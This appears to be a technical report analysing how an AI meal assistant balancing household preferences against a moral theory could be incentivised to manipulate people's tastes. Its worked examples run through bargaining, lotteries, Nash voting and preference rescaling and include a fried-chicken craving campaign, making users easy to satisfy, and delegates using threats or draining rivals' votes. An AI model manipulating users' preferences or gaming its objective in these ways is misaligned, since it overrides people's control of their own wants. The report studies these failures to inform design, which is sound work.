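Normalization methods set an exchange rate between P and R and then add up the scores. Bargaining methods treat the two components as parties with different interests and choose what they would agree on. Depending on the version, R can veto the fried-chicken campaign, or the assistant runs the campaign with some probability or with certainty. The result depends largely on what would happen if the parties failed to agree.

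### Delegates, votes and deals

In *Moral uncertainty – towards a solution?*, Bostrom (2009) proposed that a person who is unsure about morality should imagine a parliament. Each moral theory sends delegates in proportion to the person's credence in it. The delegates bargain for support on various issues and then vote, and the person does what the parliament decides. This parliament is only a way for a single agent to reach a decision, whereas the one Dale and Saad favour consists of actual AI systems.

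Bargaining lets a theory with little credence prevail on the issues where it has most at stake, if its delegates concede on other issues. In Bostrom's example, someone has 90% credence in egoism and 10% in total utilitarianism. Their parliament would mostly let them live selfishly, but it might have them donate part of their income to research on threats to humanity's survival.

Bostrom called the model a metaphor and left its rules open. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, suggest proportional-chances voting. Before a vote, the delegates can trade votes, propose new options or agree on a compromise. Each then votes for one option, and an option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Even a small bloc has some chance of getting its way, so a majority has a reason to offer it concessions. The delegates believe this lottery will decide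 the outcome, but the parliament actually enacts the option with the most votes.

Newberry and Ord apply the model to a woman called Kira, who is choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The theory she finds most credible, at 40%, permits only the pie. The clams are most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the lentil curry, which few delegates prefer but none strongly oppose. They don't derive this result, because they don't specify how strongly the delegates feel.

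In the meal assistant's case, P's delegates would reject the creamy curry as a compromise. Suppose P has 51 of the 100 delegates. If everyone votes for their favourite, P's delegates expect a 51% chance of the fried-chicken campaign and a 49% chance of lentils. By this report's calculation, that is worth 54 points to them, and the curry is worth only 10. No other option or mixture would be better for both sides, so they make no deal. The campaign gets 51 votes, and the assistant runs it. If P had 49 delegates, the assistant would order lentils. The threshold p* is therefore 0.5, and a stronger craving wouldn't change it.

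### The weighted Nash rule

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, leave out the voting and use a formula from bargaining theory, which economists developed to predict or recommend agreements between people. The formula starts from a disagreement point, which is what happens, and what each party gets, if bargaining fails. Let d_P and d_R be the scores of the disagreement point on P and R. The rule discards any option that scores below d_P on P or below d_R on R. From the remaining options, it selects the one that maximizes

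(P − d_P)^p × (R − d_R)^(1−p)

Each bracket is one party's gain compared with failing to reach a deal, and the exponent is that party's credence. This is a weighted form of the Nash bargaining solution, which usually gives all parties equal weight.

The rule doesn't need an exchange rate. If the household rates its dinners out of 1,000 instead of 10, every option's product grows by the same factor, so the best option stays the same. Adding a constant to all of P's scores also changes nothing, because the constant cancels in the subtraction. Splitting a theory into two identical theories that share its credence doesn't change the result either, since the exponents add up to the same total.

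Suppose the disagreement point is doing nothing (N), which scores 0 on both components. At p = 0.5, the product is √(10 × 8) = 8.9 for the curry and √(6 × 10) = 7.7 for the lentils, so the assistant orders curry, as it would at any p above 0.30. The rule excludes the campaign because its R score of −10 is lower than the score of 0 for doing nothing. As long as R has any credence, the assistant never runs the campaign, however strong a craving it could create. These figures and the later ones for the meal assistant are this report's own calculations.

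This is the outcome a designer might have hoped for, and no choice of k in a weighted sum could produce it.

However, R's delegates have this veto only if manipulation is worse than doing nothing. Suppose the household's usual shopping includes so much steak that N scores −20 on R. The campaign now scores 10 points above N on R and 100 points above it on P. At p = 0.5 its product is √(100 × 10) = 31.6, compared with √(10 × 28) = 16.7 for the curry, so the assistant manipulates, as it does at any p above 0.31. The campaign and its score on R have not changed, but the household's habits are now worse for animals, so R's delegates have more to lose if the talks fail.

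R's delegates also have no reason to veto a manipulation that doesn't lower the score on R. If the assistant can make the household crave the curry, this option scores 100 on P and still 8 on R, so it beats the plain curry at every p above zero.

A wholly indifferent R causes a different problem. According to R, no option is better than failing to reach a bargain, so every product is zero and all options tie. Greaves lists this among the method's open problems in *The Parliamentary Model of Moral Uncertainty*. It arises whenever an agent has any credence in a theory that values all outcomes equally, whereas such a theory has no effect on the ranking in a weighted sum.

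### Lotteries

So far, the assistant has had to choose a single option. As is usual in bargaining theory, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt assume that an agent can also choose by lottery. Allowing lotteries weakens R's veto.

Suppose the assistant runs the campaign with probability q and orders lentils otherwise. The expected scores are 6 + 94q on P and 10 − 20q on R. With a q of 7%, that gives 12.6 and 8.6, which beats the curry's 10 and 8 on both components. The delegates therefore have no use for the curry, and only q remains to be settled. The product is largest where a small increase in q would add as much to P's side, in proportional terms, as it takes from R's:

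p × 94/(6 + 94q) = (1−p) × 20/(10 − 20q)

Solving for q gives

q = (1060p − 120)/1880

The bargain includes the campaign with some probability once p exceeds 0.113. That probability is 22% at p = 0.5 and approaches 50% as p approaches 1. It can't go higher, because at 50% R's expected score is 0, which is no better than failure.

At p = 0.5, R's expected score is 5.6, compared with 8 when the assistant had to choose a single option. P's rises from 10 to 26.5. R's delegates would therefore prefer a parliament without lotteries.

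A stronger craving hardly changes the bargain. Raising its value from 100 to 1,000 increases the campaign's probability at p = 0.5 from 22% to 25%, and no craving can raise it above 25%. A severe penalty has a large effect, though. If R scores the campaign at −1,000, the campaign has a chance of being chosen only when p exceeds 0.933, and its probability always stays below 1%. For any p between 0.385 and 0.933, the assistant serves the curry. Range and variance normalization limited the effect of both payoffs and penalties, because the campaign's scores helped to set the scale. In the bargain, the disagreement point doesn't depend on the campaign, so a larger penalty under R isn't scaled down. The larger penalty also has no effect on the choice between the honest dinners.

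The bargain also implies an exchange rate, k, which equals P's gain divided by R's at the solution. For the original menu at p = 0.5, k is 26.5/5.6, or about 4.7. At exactly this rate, a weighted sum gives the lentils and the campaign the same score, so every possible value of q ties, and only the bargain selects q = 22%.

### Partial manipulation

Manipulating only some people can have the same effect as a lottery, so forbidding the assistant to randomize may not restore R's veto. Suppose the assistant serves 1,000 similar households, and P and R average their scores over all of them. If it runs the campaign in 218 households and orders lentils for the rest, the averages are 26.5 on P and 5.6 on R, the same as in the lottery. The assistant could also manipulate people on only some issues, creating cravings for some meals and leaving other tastes alone, with the same result if the scores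 add up across meals in the same proportions. To block partial manipulation, R would have to count any manipulation as worse than doing nothing, no matter how few people or issues it affected.

The rule is indifferent between manipulating 218 households for certain and a 21.8% chance of manipulating all 1,000. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt treat this as a flaw. In their example, James has a charity budget and is torn between a theory that favours fighting poverty and one that favours animal welfare. Many people in his position want to split the money, and the Nash rule can recommend this even if neither theory implies diminishing returns to giving. But the rule ranks a weighted coin flip that sends the whole budget to one cause equally with the split. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split the money would accept the coin flip.

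The two methods also differ when the assistant decides repeatedly. If it draws a new lottery every week, with a 22% chance of the campaign each time, there is a 91% chance that it will run the campaign at least once in ten weeks. If the craving lasts, the household will very likely end up with it. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* raises a similar objection to all voting by lottery. Suppose a theory with 0.1% credence favours shutting down the internet forever. An agent that draws a lottery at every step will eventually shut it down. Drawing only once, before deployment, would help in principle. But different teams may deploy many agents with different credences, and every later change to an agent's credences might require another draw.

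### The disagreement point

When people bargain, the disagreement point is what would happen if they walked away. Moral theories don't literally bargain, so Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find no obvious fact about what would happen if the theories failed to agree. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt therefore treat the choice of disagreement point as part of designing the method. One disagreement point they suggest is doing nothing.

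Another is a random dictator, a lottery that picks each theory's favourite option with a probability equal to the credence in that theory. The meal assistant's lottery picks the campaign with probability p and lentils otherwise. No option or mixture is better for both theories, so the bargain's outcome is this lottery. At p = 0.5 the campaign has a 50% chance, although the menu and the formula are the same as before.

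Greaves points out that when there are only two options to mix, the stakes never affect the bargain. Suppose someone is 90% confident that eating meat is permissible and slightly preferable, and 10% confident that it is seriously wrong. Under the bargain, they eat meat with 90% probability, however serious the wrong would be.

Alternatively, a designer could give each party the worst score it gets on any available option, or on any option the parties could reasonably agree on, meaning those on the Pareto frontier, where neither party can gain unless the other loses. A designer could also start from the curry, which is what the household wants now. The table shows the campaign's probability at p = 0.5 under each rule, assuming lotteries are possible. The last column adds the foie gras, which scores 0 on P and −100 on R.

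| If bargaining fails | Original menu | R scores the campaign at −1,000 | Foie gras also on the menu |
|---|---|---|---|
| The assistant serves the curry | 7% | 0% | 7% |
| The assistant does nothing | 22% | 0% | 22% |
| Each party gets its worst score on any option | 47% | 44% | 100% |
| Each party gets its worst score on the Pareto frontier | 50% | 48% | 50% |
| A random dictator decides | 50% | 49% | 50% |

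The disagreement point matters more here than the product formula. A severe penalty removes the manipulation completely under the first two rules but barely reduces it under the other three. This is because, under those three, the worse the campaign is according to R, the more R's delegates lose if the talks fail. With a random dictator as the disagreement point, the severe penalty makes failure score −495 on R, and R's delegates accept a 49% chance of the campaign to avoid a 50% chance.

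The first rule is the most restrictive. When the disagreement point is the curry, the campaign's probability stays between 4% and 10% for any p. If the talks fail, P's delegates get a dinner that the household already likes, so they can't claim credit for a craving that doesn't exist yet.

Other bargaining models specify what each theory owns at the start. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) describes an approach that divides a person's resources among representatives of each theory, in proportion to the person's credence in that theory, and then lets the representatives bargain. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty* considers a similar division, in which a woman, J, splits her charitable donations between two causes in proportion to her credences.

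Dividing a donation seems harmless because each theory's share goes to a cause it values. If the meal assistant divided its 1,000 households the same way at p = 0.5, P's representatives would receive 500 and would do best by running the campaign in all of them. This is the random dictator's result spread across households. A designer who considers the division fair should therefore also ask whether influence over people's preferences is a resource that P should own.

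### Two meanings of independence

With single options and doing nothing as the disagreement point, the assistant serves the curry at p = 0.5 whether or not the campaign is on the menu. Under range or variance normalization, adding the campaign made it switch to lentils. The Nash rule avoids this switch because it satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that removing options the parties didn't choose doesn't change their choice, as long as the disagreement point stays the same. The rule satisfies this because the option with the highest product still has the highest product on a shorter menu.

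Greaves and Cotton-Barratt warn that social choice theorists usually use this name for a different condition, from the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow's condition requires that the collective ranking of two options depend only on how the parties rank those two. It considers changes in the parties' preferences while the available options stay fixed. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* attributes to Arrow a condition about adding an available action, which is closer to Nash's condition.

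The Nash rule fails Arrow's condition. Suppose the household runs out of food, so that doing nothing now scores −100 on P instead of 0, while the scores for curry and lentils stay the same. The gains on P are now nearly equal, at 110 for the curry and 106 for the lentils. At p = 0.5 the lentils have the higher product, so the assistant orders them. The household gets less of what it wants because failed talks would now be much worse for its delegates.

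*Intertheoretic utility comparison* finds that Pareto normalizations without a dictator depend on irrelevant alternatives. This is compatible with Nash's condition, which applies only while the disagreement point stays fixed. If that point moves, an irrelevant option can still change the result. In the table, neither party wants the foie gras, but adding it lowers R's worst score and so raises the probability of the campaign from 47% to 100%.

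Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate the problem with a grant-maker called Abdullah, who receives a proposal to inject rats with randomly selected chemicals. This proposal is worse than another one according to both of his moral theories, so its arrival shouldn't affect his choice among the rest. They suggest using only the Pareto frontier to set the disagreement point. But they add that normalization could also measure variance only on the frontier, so bargaining has no real advantage over it in this respect.

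### Trades across decisions

Bargaining can produce better compromises when it covers several decisions at once. In an example from Greaves and Cotton-Barratt, Jenny has to decide whether to kill one person or let two die, and whether to give money to local homeless people or to reducing the risk of human extinction. She has equal credence in utilitarianism, which makes the donation the far more important decision, and common-sense morality, which makes the killing far more important. If she takes the decisions separately, the Nash rule requires a coin flip for each. If she takes them together, she follows common-sense morality on the killing and utilitarianism on the donation, so she lets the two die and gives the money to reducing extinction risk. This scores 9 out of 10 on both theories.

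The same kind of trade can lead to the manipulation that P favors. Suppose the meal assistant also buys the household's eggs. Switching from caged to free-range eggs raises the score on R by 30 points and lowers the score on P by 5, and if the delegates don't agree, nothing changes. If they decide each issue separately, without lotteries, R's delegates veto the campaign and P's veto the free-range eggs, so the result is curry and caged eggs. But they can agree on the campaign and free-range eggs if they decide both issues together.

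| Package | P | R | Product at p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curry and caged eggs | 10 | 8 | 8.9 |
| Curry and free-range eggs | 5 | 38 | 13.8 |
| Campaign and caged eggs | 100 | −10 | R's delegates veto it |
| Campaign and free-range eggs | 95 | 20 | 43.6 |

The assistant chooses the last package at any p above 0.18. Both components gain compared with deciding separately, and R's delegates have given up their veto in exchange for better treatment of hens. This may be a reasonable trade if R counts only animal suffering. But no delegates represented the household as it is now, because P's delegates represent the household that will crave chicken. If the designer cares about the household's control over its own tastes, some component has to include that control.

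Newberry and Ord describe a dilemma about how many decisions to put before the parliament at once. If it takes them one at a time, it may choose a series of options that is worse on every theory than another available series. If it considers all of a person's decisions together, it avoids this, but working out the result becomes too complex to be of much practical use. They compare the dilemma with the choice between narrow and broad normalization. When manipulation is at issue, the broader agenda also gives P's delegates more to offer R's delegates in return for their consent.

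### Threats and remaining fanaticism

If the disagreement point depends on what the delegates would do after the talks failed, they can gain by making threats. P's delegates could threaten to order foie gras. This scores 0 on P, the same as doing nothing, so they would lose nothing by carrying out the threat. For R's delegates, failure would now score −100 instead of 0, so they would prefer the campaign, which scores −10. If p is above 0.19, the assistant then runs the campaign with certainty. In Newberry and Ord's parliament, P's delegates could make the same threat by promising to vote for the foie gras.

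Because the parliament is imaginary, its designer can set rules that no real parliament could enforce. Newberry and Ord stipulate that the delegates don't know how the parliament really counts their votes. The designer could also stipulate that nobody makes threats, or fix the disagreement point independently of what the delegates would do. But if the delegates are trained agents, the designer has to enforce these rules in training.

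A badly chosen disagreement point can also bring back fanaticism, in which a theory with tiny credence determines the decision. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the Nash rule gives such a theory its favourite option outright only if failure to agree is far worse than that option according to the more credible theory, and only slightly worse than the alternatives according to the less credible one. If failure scored −10,000 on R and 0 on P, the assistant would run the fried-chicken campaign at any p above about 0.002, because R's delegates would accept almost anything to avoid failure and P's would lose little from it.

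Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash rule somewhat more resistant to fanaticism than maximizing expected choiceworthiness, but not immune to it. They are unsure whether the examples that worry people meet the condition, because that depends on the disagreement point. They tentatively prefer a version of expected choiceworthiness. Their main objections to the Nash rule are that it tolerates coin flips and that its results depend on which decisions one considers together.

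### Nash voting in trained agents

Ecoffet and Lehman trained agents that choose actions by a vote among moral theories. Their method, Nash voting, is named after another of Nash's ideas, the Nash equilibrium, in which no party can do better by changing only its own strategy. The theories compete and never reach an agreement. Each theory is represented by a separate neural network, and every network gets the same budget of votes for an episode. At each step, a network can vote for or against each action, and larger votes use up more of its budget. The agent weights each network's votes by the credence in its theory, adds them up and takes the action with the highest total.

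In the basic trolley problem, the theory with more credence always won, whether one person or ten were on the track. Only one decision mattered, so the networks gained nothing by saving votes. When an episode contained two trolley problems and the networks had no information about the stakes of the second, they sometimes saved votes during the first, and the number of people at risk then affected the result.

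Nash voting also failed to produce compromises. In the three-option trolley problem, agents using variance voting often compromised by diverting the trolley toward two people. Agents trained with Nash voting never chose this option, apart from minor artifacts, even when the credences were almost equal. They pushed the large man or did nothing, depending on which theory had more credence.

The networks failed to compromise partly because each one knew exactly which opponent it faced and could vote tactically. In another version, Ecoffet and Lehman varied the networks' goals at random during training and added a third set of preferences. Agents trained this way sometimes chose the compromise. Variance voting avoids the problem because it leaves no way to exaggerate a theory's preferences.

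The meal assistant would have the same two problems if it used Nash voting to make a single decision. P's network would spend its whole budget on the campaign and R's on the lentils, so p* would be 0.5 no matter how strong the craving or how heavy the penalty. The assistant would also never serve the curry.

Nash voting did better than variance voting when Ecoffet and Lehman added the doomsday option that neither theory wanted, because the agent's other choices stayed the same. They suspect, but haven't proved, that Nash voting can still lead to outcomes that are worse for every theory, as competition often does.

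Training was often unstable, and the map of an agent's choices kept changing. In these cases, Ecoffet and Lehman selected the map they judged most representative of the equilibrium. When they put two of the three-option problems in one episode, training never stabilized, and it is unclear whether a stable equilibrium exists. Making the cost of a vote rise with the square of its size, which economists generally consider the better design, made the results less stable.

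Ecoffet and Lehman also raise a concern they did not test. A theory's network might learn to create situations in which a rival theory has a great deal at stake, so that the rival's network uses up its votes. For example, P's network could keep proposing foie gras, which P doesn't favor, until R's network had spent its budget voting against it. P's network could then start the fried-chicken campaign without opposition. Ecoffet and Lehman suggest that methods for encouraging cooperation between learning agents might prevent this.

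## When changing people's preferences changes the scale

So far P has been a single list of scores, containing both the household's 10 for curry before the campaign and its 100 for fried chicken after it. A designer could instead treat the household's present and later wants as separate functions and normalize each on its own. A fierce craving then counts for no more than the mild taste it replaced, which removes much of the incentive to manipulate. But the assistant can still gain by giving people wants that are easy to satisfy or that agree with the moral theory.

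### A separate scale for each set of wants

Suppose the meal assistant can create a craving worth 100 for the fried chicken, the curry or the lentils before it serves that dish. The taste for lentils doesn't last, so the lentils still score 10 on R. If range normalization uses one scale for all wants, that scale runs from 0 to 100. If it uses separate scales, the household's present favourite scores 1, and so does any dish the household has come to crave. Unless a source is named, these and later figures are this report's own calculations.

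| Plan | R | P, one scale | P, separate scales | Total at p = 0.5, one scale | Total at p = 0.5, separate scales |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Serve curry | 0.9 | 0.10 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.95 |
| Serve lentils | 1 | 0.06 | 0.6 | 0.53 | 0.80 |
| Campaign for chicken, then serve it | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Campaign for curry, then serve it | 0.9 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
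| Campaign for lentils, then serve them | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The best campaign leads the best honest dinner by 0.47 with one scale, but by only 0.05 with separate scales. The chicken campaign now loses to plain curry at every p below 1, because it scores the same on P and 0.9 lower on R. Talking up the curry only ties with serving it, so even the smallest penalty for campaigning makes the assistant skip it. No value of k could produce these changes. Only the lentil campaign still comes out ahead.

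Separate scales also stop a system from turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, even if it judges each step by his preferences at that moment. If each scale runs from 0 to 1, the natural Bob scores being left alone at 1 and exposure at 0, and the converted Bob does the reverse. Over H steps, leaving him alone totals H. Exposing him totals H − 1, because the first exposure scores 0, so leaving him alone scores higher however long the run. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that the conflict between Bob's two states of mind depends on the numbers they chose, and in this example changing the scale is enough to remove the incentive.

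But suppose the natural Bob would most like a good documentary, which the system can't supply, so leaving him alone scores only 0.9 per step, or 0.9H over H steps. Converting him again gives the higher total once the run is longer than ten steps. The converted Bob is easier to satisfy, though he cares no more about his conspiracy theories than the natural Bob cares about documentaries. Separate scaling doesn't prevent the problem that Carroll and colleagues point out, which is that a system optimized straightforwardly to satisfy people's future preferences will try to make those preferences easier to satisfy.

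A 0–1 scale can also prevent an AI from influencing people in good ways. Diana, who hates being nudged off the couch but is glad of it afterwards, has the same scores as Bob, so her AI trainer would leave her on the couch. More generally, the scale can't represent someone coming to care more about things. If a treatment for depression restored a person's strong desires, and these were satisfied to the same degree as the person's desires before treatment, P would not change.

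### Choosing whom to ask

The child who asks its mother for career advice makes a similar choice between goals. It asks her despite a one-point penalty under both goals, because she will say "banker", which earns 10 points, while its father would say "doctor", which earns 1.

Dividing each goal's scores by their range doesn't change this, because both ranges are already 1. With the penalty, asking the mother scores 9 under the banker goal and asking the father scores 10, while under the doctor goal they score 0 and 1. The bias disappears only if the child also subtracts each goal's worst score. Asking the mother then scores 0 under both goals and asking the father scores 1, so the child asks its father.

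The original example assumes that the child always succeeds. Suppose it could also fail in either career, and that failure scores 0 before the penalty. The banker goal then ranges from −1 to 10 and the doctor goal from −1 to 1. When both goals are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, becoming a banker after asking the mother scores 0.91, and becoming a doctor after asking the father scores 1. The child again asks its father. But if it could become only a mediocre doctor, with a rescaled score of 0.6, it would go back to asking its mother. After rescaling, a goal no longer has an advantage because its numbers are larger, but it still has one if it is easier to achieve.

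Armstrong and colleagues define riggability without referring to how easy the goals are. After a complete run h, which consists of everything the agent did and observed, a learning process gives each possible goal G a probability P(G | h). Averaging the goals with these probabilities produces an expected goal:

e(h) = Σ P(G | h) · G

Before the run ends, the agent can calculate the average of e(h) over all the ways the run might go under a given policy. The process is unriggable if, from every point in the run, this average is the same for every policy, and riggable otherwise. The child's process is riggable because asking the mother always leads to the banker goal and asking the father always leads to the doctor goal. If each parent were equally likely to give either answer, asking either one would give an expected goal of half banker and half doctor, so the process would be unriggable.

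Unriggable processes can still permit manipulation. In another of the paper's examples, a coin flip decides whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and its goal is for its own side to win. Before the flip, the agent can swap the goals but not the sides, so that its goal becomes for its opponent to win. With or without the swap, the expected goal is an even mixture of "white wins" and "black wins", so the process is unriggable. But the agent swaps the goals, because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. Both goals already run from 0 to 1, so range normalization has no effect.

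### What the relabelling theorem proves

Armstrong and colleagues proved that a process is riggable exactly when some affine relabelling σ of its goals would make the agent give up reward on all of them. A relabelling is affine if σ((1−q)G + qG′) = (1−q)σ(G) + qσ(G′).

The proof constructs such a relabelling. Applied to the child without the penalty, it gives these scores.

| Goal after relabelling | Ask the mother | Ask the father |
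|---|---|---|
| Banker | 1 | 2 |
| Doctor | −1 | 0 |

Asking the father scores one point higher than asking the mother on either goal. But if the child asks its mother, the banker goal counts and the child scores 1, while if it asks its father, the doctor goal counts and it scores 0. So the child asks its mother.

This proves that every riggable process has a harmful relabelling, but not that range normalization is one. Without the penalty, each original goal gave the same score whichever parent the child asked. Multiplying a goal by a positive number and adding a constant can't make those scores differ, so the relabelling in the proof is more than a change of scale. Range normalization would undo the harm in the table. With each goal's worst score set to 0, asking the mother scores 0 and asking the father scores 1 under both goals.

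Separate range normalization isn't always an affine relabelling either, because it can fail to preserve averages. Suppose the banker goal gives 1 for becoming a banker and 0 for anything else, and the doctor goal does the same for becoming a doctor. The mother names one of the two careers with equal probability, while the father says either is worth 0.5. The expected goal is the same whichever parent the child asks, so the process is unriggable. The child still prefers to ask the mother, because it can then get 1 by entering the career she names.

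Separate scaling stretches the father's answer until either career is worth 1. The expected goal now depends on whom the child asks, so rescaling makes an unriggable process riggable. The child also has no reason to find out which career is right, and it asks its father if its mother is slightly harder to reach. Similarly, a meal assistant that uses separate scales could prefer a household that is vaguely content with two dishes to one that has worked out which it likes.

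### Making wants agree with the moral theory

The lentil campaign stayed ahead on separate scales because it ended the conflict between P and R. A simpler case shows how strong this incentive can be. Two meals, A and B, are scored from 0 to 1. Based on the household's present wants, A scores 1 and B scores 0.2, while under R, A scores 0.4 and B scores 1. P has a weight of 0.6.

| Plan | P | R | Cost | Total |
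|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver A | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.76 |
| Deliver B | 0.2 | 1 | 0 | 0.52 |
| Persuade people to want B, then deliver it | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

Persuasion scores highest even though the new preference is no stronger than the old one on these scales. Delivering A scores 0.4 + 0.6p, delivering B scores 1 − 0.8p, and persuasion scores 0.95 whatever the weight p. The assistant therefore persuades at any p between about 0.06 and 0.92.

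Earlier manipulations had a single threshold p*, but here either raising or lowering p far enough removes the incentive. At p = 1 the assistant has no reason to change what people want, because A already satisfies them fully, and at p = 0 what they want doesn't matter. Persuasion beats the two honest plans by the most, 0.29, at p = 0.43, where those plans tie. A designer who balances the components because both seem important is therefore close to the point where the assistant gains most from changing people's preferences so that the components agree.

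The assistant also gives up reward on every goal in this example. If it delivered B without the persuasion, it would avoid the 0.05 penalty and score higher by both the old wants and the new ones, and R would be no worse off. The assistant uses persuasion only because it changes which wants count. So this behaviour can occur on ordinary 0–1 scales, without any special relabelling.

To stop the persuasion at p = 0.6, R would have to score the persuaded household below 0.525 instead of 1. R would then be treating changing someone's mind about dinner as nearly half as serious as the difference between its best and worst outcomes. A milder penalty would be enough if persuasion had greater drawbacks or worked only partly. For instance, the assistant would deliver A if people came to score B at less than 0.68.

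### Why zero points matter

When P was one function, adding a constant to it raised every option's total equally, so only the units mattered. With separate functions, the one for the new wants applies only if the assistant changes the household's mind, so adding a constant to it raises the total of every plan that includes a campaign but not the totals of the honest plans. A normalization method therefore has to fix the zero point as well as the unit.

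The choice of zero point can give an AI an incentive to change the shape of people's tastes. Suppose one household scores three dishes at 1, 0.9 and 0, and another scores them at 1, 0.1 and 0. The first is happy with two of the dishes and the second with only one. Both sets of scores have the same range and the same standard deviation, 0.45. The table shows what each household's favourite scores under different conventions.

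| Unit | Zero point | Favourite of the household that likes two dishes | Favourite of the household that likes one dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Worst score | 1 | 1 |
| Range | Mean score | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| Standard deviation | Worst score | 2.22 | 2.22 |
| Standard deviation | Mean score | 0.82 | 1.41 |

Statisticians usually set the mean to zero and the standard deviation to one. An assistant that scaled a household's preferences this way and could always serve the favourite dish would score higher if the household disliked nearly everything else, because disliking the other dishes lowers the mean and puts the favourite further above it. The assistant would therefore have a reason to make people dislike most things other than the one it provides.

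This incentive grows with the length of the menu. If a household cares about only one of 100 dishes, that dish scores 9.95 standard deviations above the mean. The household's favourite would score 1.71 if its tastes were evenly spaced. If it disliked one dish and was equally happy with the rest, each of the other 99 would score 0.10. If the household's initial tastes and R's scores are both evenly spaced, the assistant would make the household care about only one dish at any p above 0.29, even if that dish was R's worst and the household's present favourite was R's best.

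Setting the worst score to zero has a milder, opposite effect when the assistant can't be sure of delivering the favourite. On the range scale, the household that likes two dishes scores 0.9 when it gets its second choice, while the fixated household scores 0.1, so the assistant has a reason to make people undemanding. Suppose instead that the mean is set to zero and the standard deviation is the unit. If the assistant delivers the second choice whenever it can't deliver the favourite, it prefers the fixated household only when it can deliver the favourite more than two thirds of the time.

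### Comparing the selves of one person

People face a similar problem of scale when a decision will change what they value, as adopting a child might. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew proposes that a person facing such a decision treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values, and choose by a weighted average of their utilities. He also defends this average against the objection that the utilities of different selves can't be compared.

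His adoption example, in which parenthood scored 38 and remaining child-free scored 12, shows how much depends on that defense. Changing the zero point of the future parent's scale can reverse the decision, just as changing the unit can. Suppose we subtract 110 from all of her scores, so that she values parenthood at 18 instead of 128. Her preferences are the same, but parenthood now scores 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 18 = 10.5, so the person remains child-free.

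If we put each self on its own 0–1 scale and consider only these two options, the present self scores a child-free life at 1 and parenthood at 0, while the future parent scores parenthood at 1. Adoption's total is then the future self's weight, and staying child-free totals 1, so no weight below 1 would favour adoption. The same rule that protects Bob from conversion would also rule out almost any change people don't already want, even one that would make their lives much richer.

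A designer might accept this restriction for an AI even if a person shouldn't accept it for herself. In Pettigrew's example, the person who chooses is the one whose values will change, and she can take responsibility for the weights. The meal assistant chooses for others and scores higher if their preferences change in a convenient way. In his work on nudges, Pettigrew discusses a worry from L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein that people may judge a nudge legitimate afterwards only because it changed their values. Separate scales limit how much that later approval can add to P but don't exclude it.

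### Scales recalculated during operation

Once people's wants have changed, a designer may want to recalculate the scales. Narrow normalization does this automatically because it rescales every function for each new menu, but the resulting choices can form a cycle. *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* proves this with three theories, three options and the weights and scores in this table. This report adds the names of the theories and dishes.

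| Function | Weight | Steak | Chicken | Lentils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral theory | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Present wants | 0.3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Later wants | 0.3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

When a menu has only two dishes, narrow statistical methods ignore how strong each preference is and choose the dish with more total weight behind it. In these pairwise choices, chicken beats steak by 0.7 to 0.3, lentils beat chicken by 0.7 to 0.3, and steak beats lentils by 0.6 to 0.4. An assistant that starts with steak and can swap dishes for a small fee might therefore pay three times, switching to chicken, then to lentils, then back to steak.

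With only R and a single P, choices between pairs of dishes can't form a cycle like this, because the component with more weight determines the choice whenever the two rank the dishes differently. Splitting P into present and later wants adds a third function, which makes cycles possible. A fixed scale prevents them. If the assistant used the full range of 2 for every function on every menu, lentils would total 0.55, chicken 0.50 and steak 0.45, so it would choose lentils over either alternative.

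A broad method can also lead to regret if it measures spread using the agent's current beliefs about which options will come up. *Statistical normalization methods* warns that an agent might have to choose one option while knowing that it would later wish it had chosen another, because the scale would have changed. Suppose the assistant normalizes by expected variance and believes that a chicken campaign is possible in 1% of decisions. Its p* is 0.22, so at p = 0.3 it starts one. If it then learns that such campaigns are possible in 10% of decisions, p* rises to 0.38, and by the new scale it should have served an honest dinner. Basing the scale on the agent's fundamental prior avoids this.

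A learning agent may have no stable scale if its policy affects the variances that set the weights, as in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*. Ecoffet and Lehman construct a case in which the policy never settles. An agent with equal credence in two theories must choose between two paths. Each theory prefers a different path by 100 points, and each path leads to another decision in which the theory that preferred that path has more at stake.

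If the agent takes the first path, the average variance is 1,252 for the first theory and 1,300 for the second. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives the first theory slightly more influence, so the agent should switch to the second path. The case is symmetrical, so switching gives the second theory more influence, and the agent should switch back. Each theory loses some influence when the agent takes the path it recommends. A policy that chose each path half the time would be stable, and Ecoffet and Lehman outline an untested training method they expect would find it.

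The variances did settle in all the paper's experiments, and in this constructed case the agent keeps switching only if its credence in each theory is between about 0.495 and 0.505. But the unstable range can be much wider. It runs from 0.17 to 0.526 for a meal assistant that counts the chicken campaign in the variances only when it intends to run the campaign.

### Who gains when the weights change

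Whether an AI would try to influence the recalculation depends on how the designer builds the objective. Suppose P and R each have a delegate that cares only about its own component, and the assistant sets k by range normalization before each dinner. P's delegate gains if k falls, and it could lower k from 5 to 0.91 by asking the supplier to start offering foie gras. The assistant would then run the chicken campaign at p = 0.5.

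R's delegate can also gain from an option that the assistant never uses, because adding the campaign to the assistant's options switches its choice from curry to lentils at p = 0.5. So R's delegate has a reason to help the assistant learn how to manipulate the household, as long as the assistant never does it. Ecoffet and Lehman worry about the same kind of contest, in which theories drain their rivals' voting budgets, but here the delegates compete over the scale instead of the votes.

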